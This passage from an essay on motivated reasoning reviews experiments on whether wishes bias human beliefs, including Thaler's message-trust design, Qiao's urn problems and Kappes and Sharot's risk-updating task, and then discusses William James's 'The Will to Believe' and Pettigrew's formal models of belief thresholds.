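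Leaning towards one conclusion can improve accuracy. Because cancer is rare, a radiologist makes fewer mistakes if she leans towards "no cancer" and requires strong evidence to conclude otherwise. An observer who didn't know cancer was rare might think she was being optimistic.

Hahn and Harris also doubt that wishes directly raise people's estimates of probability. They report that controlled laboratory studies had generally failed to find this "elusive wishful thinking effect", a phrase they take from Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu. Bar-Hillel and colleagues did find signs of it in predictions for the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups, but on closer examination these seemed to arise because some teams were more prominent in people's minds.

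A wish could still affect belief through prominence, though. Fans think about the team they want to win, and may form a fair judgement from a lopsided set of facts. Hahn and Harris regard this as less serious than distorting the facts, because someone who chooses where to look can't fully control what she finds there, but the wish would still have affected the belief. Their survey also predates the factory game by Gesiarz and colleagues, in which people did lean towards the welcome answer in the laboratory.

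### Drifting apart without a mistake

Standard Bayesian reasoning limits how much the sceptics can explain, because someone who follows it cannot expect future evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. Before Helen opens her study, she thinks there is a 0.74 chance that it will report deterrence, which would raise her credence to 0.97, and a 0.26 chance that it will report the opposite, which would lower it to 0.69. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.9, her current credence. If partisans can foresee that more reading will make them more partisan, ordinary inference cannot fully explain the change.

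Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that apparent wishful belief could come from ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how confident to be. He illustrates this with a word puzzle. Someone tosses a coin and shows a player a string such as S?LV?R. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make an English word, and if it landed tails, it can't. A player who finds a word knows the coin landed heads. A player who finds nothing can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it, so her confidence in heads should fall less sharply. Dorst argues that over many rounds her average confidence in heads can rise above one half without any irrationality. If the rule is reversed for another group, their average confidence shifts towards tails, and in his experiment the two groups did diverge.

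Looking for flaws in a study is a similar search. A clear flaw is easy to recognize once found, but failing to find one doesn't show that the study is sound. Someone who looks for flaws only in studies she disagrees with may become more confident in her own view, even if each search was worth making.

A player who knows how often she misses words can avoid the drift. If she finds half of them, her credence in heads should be 1/3 when she fails to find one. She will find a word in a quarter of rounds, so her average credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Dorst's argument therefore depends on people having good reason to be unsure what their own failures mean. That seems plausible for someone reading a statistical study, but less so for someone with years of practice at it. Even if he is right, a person's wishes might still determine which studies she searches for flaws.

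### Are better reasoners more biased?

In American surveys, opposing partisans with more education or scientific knowledge often disagree more than those with less, on questions such as climate change. If partisans disagreed only because they reasoned badly, we would expect the best reasoners to disagree least. One explanation is that able people use their ability to defend their side.

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), the legal scholar Dan Kahan found support for this using a test of reflective thinking, made up of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. He told some Americans that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and told others that climate sceptics do better. People on the left thought the test more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. The gap was widest among those who had scored highest on the test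 themselves.

A later experiment by Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues, published in 2017, set a problem with a right answer. Participants saw the results of a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of those who used the cream improved, against 84 per cent of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm, though someone who looked only at the largest number would think it worked. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same four numbers, but labelled as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Here, people who were good with numbers were much better at finding the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was wider than among people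 who were poor with numbers.

Prior belief could produce this pattern too. If someone thinks gun bans work and her first glance at the table suggests that they don't, she has reason to suspect a mistake and check the proportions. She has less reason to check when the first glance fits her belief. Only numerate people benefit from checking, so the difference would be largest among them.

Studies with larger samples have also cast doubt on the finding itself. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, recording their analysis plan before collecting the data, and did not find that numeracy magnified the bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

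In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared how people revised their beliefs with what Bayes' theorem prescribes. Their first study asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of a statement and sees TRUE should move to 75 per cent.

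People who did better on a test of reflective thinking ended up closer to the correct figure, though the association was modest. They changed their estimates more than others did after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones. This difference does not show that they were biased, because the less reflective people had overreacted to bad news for their own party, judged against the correct figure.

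This is good evidence that reflective people combine a prior with a simple signal better than others do. It is weaker evidence against Kahan's hypothesis that able people are better at finding fault with arguments, because a single word contains no argument to criticize. The standard also takes each person's stated prior as given, so it would not detect a wish that had already inflated the prior.

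A preregistered British study also counts against the idea that reflection increases bias. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people. They report motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics. On political topics, reflective people were more likely to show less of it than more, but any association was probably small. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive. An earlier summary of the study, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), described a link between reflection and *less* motivated reasoning as 20 times more likely than the rival hypothesis. That figure measures the strength of the evidence, and strong evidence can support a small effect.

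### A wish that looks like a prior

Some wishes may be impossible to detect from how people respond to evidence. Suppose a wish triples a woman's odds on a claim, whatever evidence she sees. If her prior odds are 1 to 9 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, she ends up with odds of 3 × L/9, or L/3. A woman with no wish and prior odds of 1 to 3 would end up with the same odds for every value of L. Their odds will stay equal as they see more evidence, though enough of it will bring both women to the truth.

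The political scientist Andrew Little treated this problem formally in 2025. The problem does not make all motivated reasoning undetectable, because a wish might also affect which information a person takes in. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, look for this effect by changing the order in which people learn things. Likelihood ratios multiply, so a Bayesian reaches the same final credence in any order. But a partisan can ignore criticism of her own side only if she knows which side it is aimed at, so the order may affect her final credence.

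In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot measures, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Each participant learned that politicians from one party supported the measure and politicians from the other opposed it, and read a reason for or against it. The researchers randomized which party was in favour and whether participants saw the party positions or the reason first. People judged reasons more favourably when they matched their own views, and their party's endorsement moved them more than twice as much as a reason did. Researchers often take these patterns for bias. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect of order.

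In the second study, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a measure, with no mention of parties. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the measure than those arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Everyone had the same information by the end, so knowing their side from the start seems to have changed how people interpreted it.

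The first result counts against one kind of partisan bias, but not against a wish that acts only on priors, because varying the order of presentation wouldn't reveal it. The test also assumes that people don't go back and reconsider. A voter might read a criticism, learn that it was aimed at her own party's policy and only then explain it away. Her reasoning would be motivated, but the test would show no effect of order.

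### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Defenders of motivated reasoning can reasonably reply that the priors may themselves come from wishes. Helen's 0.9 might result from years of choosing newspapers that printed what she wanted to read. She would then be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a credence she should never have had. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly argue that weighing new evidence against old is a sound strategy only if people acquired the old evidence rationally.

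They also describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto (2024) to measure the two influences separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study. Some participants did this without knowing the study's results. Both belief and support biased their judgements. This is evidence that prior belief isn't the whole explanation, but people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

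A better approach is to create the wish and randomly assign who has it, so that the two groups should start with the same beliefs on average. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the desire itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly in research on partisanship. Dawson and colleagues came close to this approach by telling students that one temperament or the other was linked to early death, as did Little and Nunnari by assigning people a side to argue.

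The experiment would also have to give both groups the same information, or record what each chose to see. A group that looks at more evidence before accepting bad news may end up with different beliefs simply because it knows more.

The credibility of the source is the hardest to hold fixed because, as Helen's example shows, a report's content can be a reason to doubt its source. Telling people how reliable the source is does not solve this if they don't believe what they are told. One solution, which Michael Thaler uses in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), is to send messages that are equally likely to be true whether they are welcome or not, given what each person already believes. An experimenter who meets all these conditions can isolate the effect of a wish formed an hour ago, but not how twenty years of wanting something has changed a person's priors.

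## What experiments show when everyone has the same information

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler avoids the problem of prior beliefs by basing each message on the participant's own guess.

### A message with no information in it

One of his questions told Americans that there had been 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. The experiment then had three steps:

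1. The participant gives a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of her beliefs. The scoring rewards her for giving that number and not a higher or lower one.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random and doesn't tell her which. True News always tells the truth, and Fake News never does. The message says only that the answer is greater, or less, than her guess.
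3. She says how likely it is that the message came from True News. Here too, an honest answer gives her the best chance of a bonus.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and then reads that the answer is greater. True News would send this message only if the figure was above 60, and Fake News only if it was below 60. By her own account, each of these has a chance of one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less than 60. It makes no difference how sure she is that crime rose under Obama, because she allowed for that when she chose her number.

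Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds a third factor to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × e^(φd)

Here d is how much more she would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible she is to such wishes. If φ is zero, the last factor, which can be called the wish factor, is 1 and only Bayes' rule is left. Since the likelihood ratio is 1 by design, any difference in trust between the two messages must come from the wish factor. Some other common mistakes can't explain such a difference, because a person who reacts too weakly to all evidence, or clings too hard to her priors, would still trust both messages equally.

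Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. They rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The nine political topics were crime under Obama, upward mobility, racial discrimination in hiring, girls' and boys' ability at maths, crime by refugees, the scientific consensus on climate change, gun laws, media bias, and which party's supporters did better in the experiment. The gap was clear on eight of the nine, and when people judged their own performance. People trusted welcome messages about 4 points more, and unwelcome ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

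Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points, but not on the neutral questions. This makes sense if their wishes had influenced their guesses before the experiment began. A Republican whose guess about murders is too high will get the message "less" from True News and "greater" from Fake News, and she would like to believe the second.

Half the participants gave a second guess after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow it when it suited their party. This suggests they weren't just cheering for their party, since someone who only wants to make a political statement can make it in her first guess and has no reason to change it afterwards. It is harder to rule out that people gave a hasty first guess, thought again on the next page and realized that their real opinion was more partisan. Thaler found no sign that they thought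 longer about one kind of message, since they spent 14.6 seconds on the page with welcome messages and 14.8 seconds with unwelcome ones. Those times also make it unlikely that the gap came from closer scrutiny of bad news, which is how Ditto explains the saliva strip results, though a one-line message contains little to scrutinise.

### News that is merely good

In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) used the same design to test whether pleasant news is enough to cause motivated reasoning. One question asked what percentage of children with acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood and bone marrow, survive for at least five years. Almost everyone would like the answer to be high, but believing that it is doesn't flatter anyone or support a party. Other questions were about infant mortality, global poverty, deaths in armed conflict and how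 happy other people say they are. In all, 1,521 people gave 5,692 ratings of good and bad news, and some of them also answered questions about politics and their own performance.

| Kind of message | Extra trust when the message was welcome | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 points | 0.7 |
| News that suited the person's party | 5.3 points | 0.8 |
| News that the person had done well | 8.5 points | 2.7 |

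The estimated effect for good news is close to zero. The data are compatible with a true effect between about −1.6 and 1.2 points, and any effect in that range is less than a third the size of the effect for politics.

People whose guesses were too optimistic trusted good news about as much as people whose guesses were too pessimistic, which suggests that the average of zero did not result from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out. On political questions, however, people whose guesses leaned too far towards their party trusted messages favouring it 7.5 points more than messages hostile to it. For everyone else, the gap was 0.4 points.

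This is a problem for the idea that the pleasure of believing something is enough to make people believe it. In Rigoli's model, for example, a reward from any source that comes with a belief lowers the evidence needed for it. Most people in Thaler's follow-up surveys expected good news of this sort to make others happier, but they didn't expect it to bias them. He concludes that a wish distorts reasoning only if the belief has a further benefit, such as protecting the person's self-image or political identity, or helping her to persuade others.

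The pleasure may also have been too weak. Someone answering an online survey for a few dollars is presumably glad if more children survive leukaemia, but the parent of a child with leukaemia has far more reason to want a high figure. Anna's hope is closer to that parent's, because it is about her own life and she has had it for a year.

### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists and psychologists first looked for unequal updating in how people respond to news about themselves, and their results conflict. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) gave people information about how their intelligence and attractiveness compared with other participants', and Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) gave people information about their intelligence. In both experiments, people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Alexander Coutts, however, found little sign of this in a similar experiment.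 Kai Barron studied news about money instead of self-image by making one state of the world pay better than another. Qiao (2026) reports in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* that Barron's participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely on average and did not respond significantly more to good news than to bad.

One reason for the conflict may be that the messages in these experiments were informative. People usually react too weakly to informative messages of every kind, and *The Fake News Effect* argues that this underreaction can hide a small bias towards good news. The results may also depend on whether people expect to learn the truth. Qiao cites an experiment by Drobner in which people favoured good news if they didn't expect to find out soon whether it was true, but treated good and bad news alike if they did. This can't be a general rule, because Thaler's participants trusted party-friendly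 messages more even though he had told them they would see all the correct answers at the end.

Psychologists have mostly used a task that Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced in 2011 to study this. A participant estimates the chance that something bad, such as a burglary, will happen to her. She then sees the average chance for people in similar circumstances, and later estimates her own chance again. An average lower than her first estimate counts as good news, and a higher one counts as bad news. Participants typically move their estimates further towards the average after good news than after bad news.

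Kappes and Sharot (2018), in *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, used this task to test whether people need to reason in order to discount bad news. Kunda's theory implies that they do, since motivated reasoners have to find arguments for what they want to believe. If so, people who are too busy to reason should treat good and bad news alike.

In the first experiment, 49 people estimated their risk of 80 unpleasant events. For some events, they had to memorize a string such as "fA72B6" just before the average risk appeared and recall it straight afterwards. They learned less when they did this, changing their estimates by 8.4 points instead of 10.2. But good news still changed estimates more than bad news, by 10.7 points overall compared with 7.9, and memorizing the string didn't shrink this gap. In the second experiment, people memorized the string before giving their second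 estimate. In the third, some averages stayed on the screen for only half a second. The gap was 2.5 points in the second experiment and 3.3 points in the third, and being busy or rushed did not reduce it in either.

Kappes and Sharot conclude that people can discount bad news without deliberation. The evidence is suggestive, but the samples were small and each experiment restricted thinking at only one moment. Someone who was remembering a string while reading the average could still explain the average away when giving her second estimate. Kappes and Sharot think this unlikely because memorizing a string at the second estimate did not reduce learning, which suggests that people had already changed their minds.

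A more basic weakness of the task is that nobody knows how far each person ought to move. Suppose one woman puts her risk of a car accident low because she rarely drives. A higher average gives her little reason to change her mind. Another woman's estimate is too high because she overestimated how common accidents are, so she ought to accept the lower average. The researchers would record that the first woman resisted bad news and the second accepted good news, although both had reasoned well. Kappes and Sharot adjusted for how far people's first estimates were from the average, but this doesn't account for what people know about themselves. Researchers also can't assign good and bad news at random, because each participant's first estimate determines which she gets. Thaler's design avoids both problems, so the 9-point gap in political trust is better evidence that wishes affect beliefs than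 the gap in these risk estimates.

### Fear and unclear evidence

Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked participants to identify patterns, some of which they knew might bring an electric shock. Participants were worse at recognizing those patterns than the harmless ones. In other versions, the threat was losing money. According to Qiao's summary, Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people stood to lose something but not when they stood to gain, and more of it when the evidence was more ambiguous.

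This seems to conflict with the experiment by Globig and colleagues, in which anxious people needed less evidence to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The results may differ because people were afraid of different things. A person who mistakes a dangerous pattern for a harmless one can stop worrying about the shock, at least for a moment. Globig's participants were worried about giving a speech, and they would still have had to give it if they had misjudged the factory.

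Experiments have produced opposite results on whether wishes have more influence where the evidence is unclear. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz that Qiao describes, random financial stakes shifted people's beliefs towards the outcome that paid better, and the shift was larger when people were less certain. But Qiao also cites a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki on feedback about the participants themselves, in which people favoured good news most when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous. Ambiguity makes it easier to dismiss bad news, but it also gives people a reason to doubt good news.

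### A push on top of the evidence

In the factory game of Gesiarz and colleagues, players saw the evidence one item at a time, which allows a closer look at where a wish affects judgement. Sixty per cent of the items from a television factory were televisions, and 60 per cent of those from a telephone factory were telephones. Each television therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of a television factory. Once a player had seen three more televisions than telephones, the combined ratio was 1.5³, or about 3.4.

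Players could watch for as long as they liked, and on average they were right 71 per cent of the time. The researchers found the same bias towards the welcome factory in a second sample of 92 people.

The best-fitting model gave players a faster build-up of evidence in the welcome factory, as well as a head start towards the welcome answer. Gesiarz and colleagues describe the faster build-up as giving more weight to welcome evidence. However, in this model the wish added a fixed amount to the rate of build-up, whatever was on the conveyor belt. They also tested versions in which the wish changed how strongly the mix of televisions and telephones affected the player, and these fitted less well. The effect is therefore more like counting a few televisions that never went past than overvaluing each one that did. Thaler's model has the same structure, since his motivated reasoner acts as if she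 had received an extra signal in favour of what she wants.

The head start matters less and less as someone keeps looking and real evidence accumulates. Looking for longer doesn't remove the effect of the faster build-up, because that effect grows along with the evidence.

The researchers also tested whether players lowered their thresholds as they grew impatient. A model with falling thresholds fitted the data worse than one with fixed thresholds, and there was no sign that thresholds fell sooner or further for welcome answers, so that kind of double standard is unlikely. But a threshold that was lower for the welcome answer from the start would look the same as a head start.

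### Choosing between explanations

Evidence outside the laboratory often has more than one possible explanation, and a wish may affect which one a person adopts. Qiao tested this with 193 students at Purdue University. They saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with 20 balls in each urn. In one of the problems, the contents were:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 14 purple, 6 orange | 5 purple, 15 orange |
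| Cart B | 7 purple, 13 orange | 17 purple, 3 orange |

A computer picked one of the four urns with equal probability and drew a ball from it. The student saw only the ball's colour and estimated the probability that the ball came from an urn marked X.

Suppose the ball is purple. If it came from cart A, it was probably from urn X, and if it came from cart B, it was probably from urn Y. The correct method considers both carts. Of the 43 purple balls, 21 are in X urns, so the probability that the ball came from urn X is 21/43, or 0.49. Some people consider only the cart that best explains the ball. They choose cart B because it has 24 purple balls and cart A has 19. Seven of cart B's purple balls are in urn X, so they answer 7/24, or 0.29.

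Each student did one set of problems in which both kinds of urn paid the same, and another in which urn X paid about 13 cents more than urn Y. The student's answers didn't affect this payment, and a separate prize rewarded accuracy. Qiao used the equal-payment set to classify the 193 students: 132 mostly took both carts into account, 33 mostly relied on the better-fitting cart, and 28 hardly moved from the starting probability.

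The extra payment raised the students' credence in urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.4 points among those who relied on a single cart. Among those who considered both, it was 0.5 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a wish makes a student count each purple ball in an X urn as if it were t balls. If she considers both carts, her odds on X become 21t to 22, so t = 1.2 raises her credence in X only from 0.49 to 0.53. If she relies only on the cart that seems to fit better, she compares 14t + 5 for cart A with 7t + 17 for cart B. She stays with cart B until t passes 12/7, or about 1.7, then switches to cart A, and her credence in X jumps from 0.41 to 0.83.

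Qiao observed jumps like this. In the problem above, seven students had given answers close to the single-cart ones when the urns paid the same, and six of them made a large jump when urn X paid more. The theory also predicts a larger effect when the two carts fit almost equally well, because a weaker wish could then change the choice. The estimates were larger in those cases, but too imprecise to confirm the prediction. The single-cart group had only 33 students, and its size depends on the statistical assumptions. Under looser assumptions, it included a third of all the students and the effect was 4.9 points, still much larger than for the others.

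People who read a study they dislike also have two possible explanations for its result, that the study is right or that it has a flaw. Helen, in the earlier example, kept a credence of 0.23 that the unwelcome study was sound. Someone who instead settles on "it must be flawed" has done what the single-cart students did, and a modest wish could decide which explanation she settles on. Barron may have found no tilt partly because his participants knew how their evidence arose, so they had no second explanation to switch to.

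### Counting an anecdote as evidence

People can also disagree about whether something is evidence at all. For *Believe What You Will*, a psychology dissertation at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff (2025) asked Americans whether "a logical truth seeker" would use a piece of information to decide if banning concealed handguns makes communities safer. Some of the 445 people in the first study read about an economist who had compared crime in several hundred cities, and others read about a doctor who had seen a shooting in a shop. In one version of the doctor's story, a man with a licence to carry a gun shot the shop assistant. In the other, the shop assistant had the licence and shot an armed attacker.

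When the information favoured people's own views on guns, 94 per cent accepted it as evidence, compared with 75 per cent when it didn't. But they accepted the doctor's story almost as often as the economist's study. The story was set at a public hearing, so they may have thought they were being asked whether officials should listen to the doctor.

Jettinghoff removed the hearing from the second study, in which 336 people each judged an economic study, a citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. This time most people accepted the economic study and rejected the rest. Participants still accepted 49 per cent of the information that favoured their views and 18 per cent of the information that didn't. In a third study, about whether taxes on the wealthy help the economy, the figures were 34 and 17 per cent.

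Jettinghoff considers the anecdotes the most telling part. Someone with good grounds for an opinion can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it, but has no similar excuse for treating a single incident as evidence about a national policy. People who accepted the citizen's experience as evidence rated its quality 2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, while those who rejected it rated it 0.4. This gap suggests that they disagreed about more than whether to call very weak evidence "evidence".

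These results are weaker evidence about wishes than Thaler's, because people brought their own opinions about guns and taxes to the experiment. A woman who already believes that gun bans work may find a story that fits her belief more typical, and mistake that for evidence, even if she has no wish for them to work. People's standard of evidence can also change for reasons other than their opinions. In the second study, 12 per cent of people accepted the citizen's experience if they had judged the economic study first, compared with 26 per cent if they had not yet seen it.

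### Whether the threshold or the credence moves

The effect is most reliable when a belief bears on people's politics or their opinion of themselves. It is small or absent when only a little money or pleasant news about strangers is at stake. Even in politics, it is modest for any single message. Political messages in *The Fake News Effect* had an average rating of 57 per cent, so a gap of 9 points between welcome and unwelcome messages corresponds to a wish factor of about 1.2. If Anna's hope had the same effect on how she read the faint line, her odds of being pregnant would be 1/9 × 3 × 1.2, or 0.4 to 1, and her credence would be 0.29 instead of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, she would still leave the question open, because reaching it would take a wish factor of 3.

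Small factors can multiply, however. If a wish raised the odds by a factor of 1.2 with each of six separate pieces of evidence, it would roughly triple them. Thaler gave people only one message on each question, so he could not observe this, but it would look like the steady push in the factory game.

The evidence better supports a change in credence than a change in thresholds alone. Thaler's and Qiao's participants gave probabilities, and Kappes and Sharot's participants estimated their own risks, so none of them had to reach a threshold before answering. If wishes changed only thresholds, these answers would have stayed the same.

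The best case for a change in threshold comes from an older kind of experiment, in which people know what share of a pack of cards is marked and predict whether the next card will be marked. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), a meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people predicted a marked card more often if it would win them money. But they found little evidence that wishes raised people's numerical estimates of probability. So people may be readier to *say* that a welcome thing will happen without being any more confident that it will. Some of these predictions may be guesses, since a person who thinks the chance is even still has to make a prediction and may pick the outcome she wants.

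Asking the same people for both a credence and a yes-or-no answer would help show whether hope lowers the threshold for saying yes. If hopeful people said yes at a credence of 0.4, and people with no stake said yes only at 0.5 or higher, then hope would have lowered the threshold, whether or not it had also changed the credence.

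## William James's case for believing what we need

In 1890 William James described how easily strong feeling produces belief. He also argued that people sometimes have a right to believe what they need. He made this case in lectures to student societies and collected three of them in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). They are "The Sentiment of Rationality", whose argument about faith dates from 1880, "Is Life Worth Living?" (1895) and "The Will to Believe" (1896).

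### The climber

In "Is Life Worth Living?", James considers what one could say to a person who thinks that life is not worth living. Part of his answer is the example of a climber who can escape his position only by a terrible leap. If the climber trusts that he can make it, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across, but if he dwells on his doubts, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James concludes that it is wise here to "believe what is in the line of your needs", because the climber can fulfil his need only by believing.

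In James's earlier version of this story, from 1880, the climber has just read an essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The climber has never made such a leap before, so he has no evidence that he can, and he dies because he refuses to believe without it.

The advice applies to beliefs that help to make themselves true, as when confidence steadies a climber's feet. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", James uses M for the whole world apart from a person's reaction to it, and x for that reaction and its results. Whether life is worth living depends on M + x. Of two people facing the same hardships, one may despair while the other finds satisfaction in standing up to them, and each will have helped to make his own verdict true. But the movements of the stars and the facts of history belong to M alone, and James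 says that a person's preferences should play no part in judging them. Whether Anna is pregnant also belongs to M alone, since hoping for a child won't make her pregnant.

James wanted to defend religious faith as well as self-confidence. He thought that many people could bear a hard life only if they trusted that their suffering served some purpose in an unseen spiritual world. That trust might make their lives worth living, but it would not obviously make the unseen world exist. James asked whether faith in the unseen world would verify itself too, and answered, "Who knows?" He suggested that God may draw strength from human loyalty, in which case the unseen world may depend partly on how people respond to it.

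James supports his case by comparing people to a dog in a laboratory. The dog can't understand that its pain may help to cure a disease, and there may be a wider world that people understand as little as the dog understands theirs. The analogy makes an unseen world easier to imagine, but it gives no reason to think that human faith could sustain one.

### Live, forced and momentous options

In *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, Magnus (2020) separates two strands in "The Will to Believe", one about the power of belief to influence an outcome and the other about the risk of drawing any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The second doesn't depend on beliefs making themselves true. Magnus thinks either strand is enough to show that people may sometimes believe without compelling evidence.

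James begins by limiting which choices his argument covers. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and he calls an option live if both hypotheses strike the person choosing as real possibilities. He expected his audience at Yale and Brown to feel some pull towards both Christianity and agnosticism, but none towards the claims of the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect.

An option is forced if one cannot avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without it is not forced, because one can stay at home, but the choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because there is no third possibility. An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. A chemist who spends a year testing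 a hypothesis faces only a trivial option, because he can drop the hypothesis if the experiments fail.

James calls an option genuine if it is live, forced and momentous. He argues that our "passional nature" may and must decide a genuine option "that cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". The term "passional nature" covers hope and fear, but also prejudice, loyalty and the influence of the people around us. He thinks a person who leaves such a question open has also let feeling decide, and also risks missing the truth.

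Anna's question doesn't qualify because, although it is live and matters a great deal to her, she can wait for a second test that will soon settle it. James says scientific questions are nearly always like this. Most people in 1896 lost nothing by having no theory of X-rays, which physicists had only just discovered, so they did best to keep weighing the evidence. But he thinks the best investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being fooled.

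James thinks the questions that do qualify concern morals, personal relations and religion. Whether another person likes me may depend on whether I assume he does and treat him warmly. In another example, a few bandits rob a whole train of braver passengers because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If each believed the rest would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. In these cases too, believing something helps make it true. Jackman (2008), in *William James*, argues that James offers them as counterexamples to the rule that feeling may never influence belief, and that he did not mean to limit his permission to such cases. If so, the permission to believe in other cases has to rest on the argument about risk.

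### Gaining truth and avoiding error

James says that anyone who wants knowledge has two aims, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" They can conflict, because a person who avoids all error by believing nothing also misses every truth. Evidence can show how probable a claim is, but not how bad it is to miss a truth compared with believing a falsehood. James thinks people settle this by temperament, and that Clifford's rule expresses a horror of being duped. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

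The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has turned this into a scoring system. In Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), a true belief earns R points and a false one costs W points. If leaving the question open scores zero, then believing a claim at a credence of c has an expected score of

c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is positive when c is greater than W/(R + W). By the same reasoning, disbelieving the claim is worthwhile when c is less than R/(R + W).

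| Reward for truth (R) | Cost of error (W) | Believe above | Disbelieve below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is the threshold Dorst derives, and it depends only on truth and error, not on practical harm or comfort. It doesn't justify a double standard, because a bold person who believes good news at a credence of 0.6 should believe bad news at 0.6 too.

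The formula also leaves less room for feelings to decide than James needs. Suppose that the evidence about God is evenly balanced and a person's credence is 0.5. If W, the penalty for a false belief, is greater than R, the reward for a true one, her threshold is above 0.5 and she should suspend judgement. If R is greater than W, as Pettigrew notes, the scoring doesn't rule out believing both that God exists and that God does not, which is why Dorst requires W to be greater. Belief, disbelief and suspending judgement have the same expected score only if R and W are equal, and only then is she free to choose according to her feelings.

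James might reply that expected scores are the wrong guide because they average over many cases. In a note to "The Sentiment of Rationality," he compares the rule of waiting for evidence to the rules of insurance. People who follow it miss some truths but do better in the long run. But he says that there is no long run for an individual deciding about religion, who has only one life and must take a chance now.

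Pettigrew has a second model that suits this reply, and he thinks it is closer to James's main concern. It uses the Hurwicz criterion, a rule from decision theory for choosing without probabilities. A person considers only the best and worst outcomes of each choice, and gives the best one a weight of h, between 0 and 1, depending on how hopeful she is. Believing a claim then scores

h × R − (1 − h) × W

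so she should believe if h is above W/(R + W). The opposite belief has the same best and worst outcomes, and therefore the same score. Someone hopeful enough should believe one or the other, and the rule doesn't say which. This matches James's thesis well, since it leaves feeling to decide where the intellect can't.

It also has a strange consequence in a case Pettigrew describes, where exactly one of nine rival claims is true and a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good. A person whose h is above 3/4 must then believe one claim and disbelieve the other eight, although she has no more reason to believe that one than any other. If she gave the claims equal chances, her credence in each would be 1/9, far below the 3/4 needed for belief. James's permission therefore depends on her being entitled to have no credence at all, even a rough one. Having only one life to decide in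 doesn't obviously entitle her to that, because a bet at poor odds is just as bad when it is the only bet she will make.

Practical needs might still affect belief by helping to set R and W. Jackman reads James as holding that the best balance between the two commandments is whichever best serves our interests, which vary by person and situation. A chemist has good reason to be cautious, while someone deciding whether to trust a friend may do better to be bold. But we have to choose the policy before the particular answer. If Anna lowered her threshold only for claims she would like to be true, R and W would become measures of comfort.

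### Whether religion is a forced option

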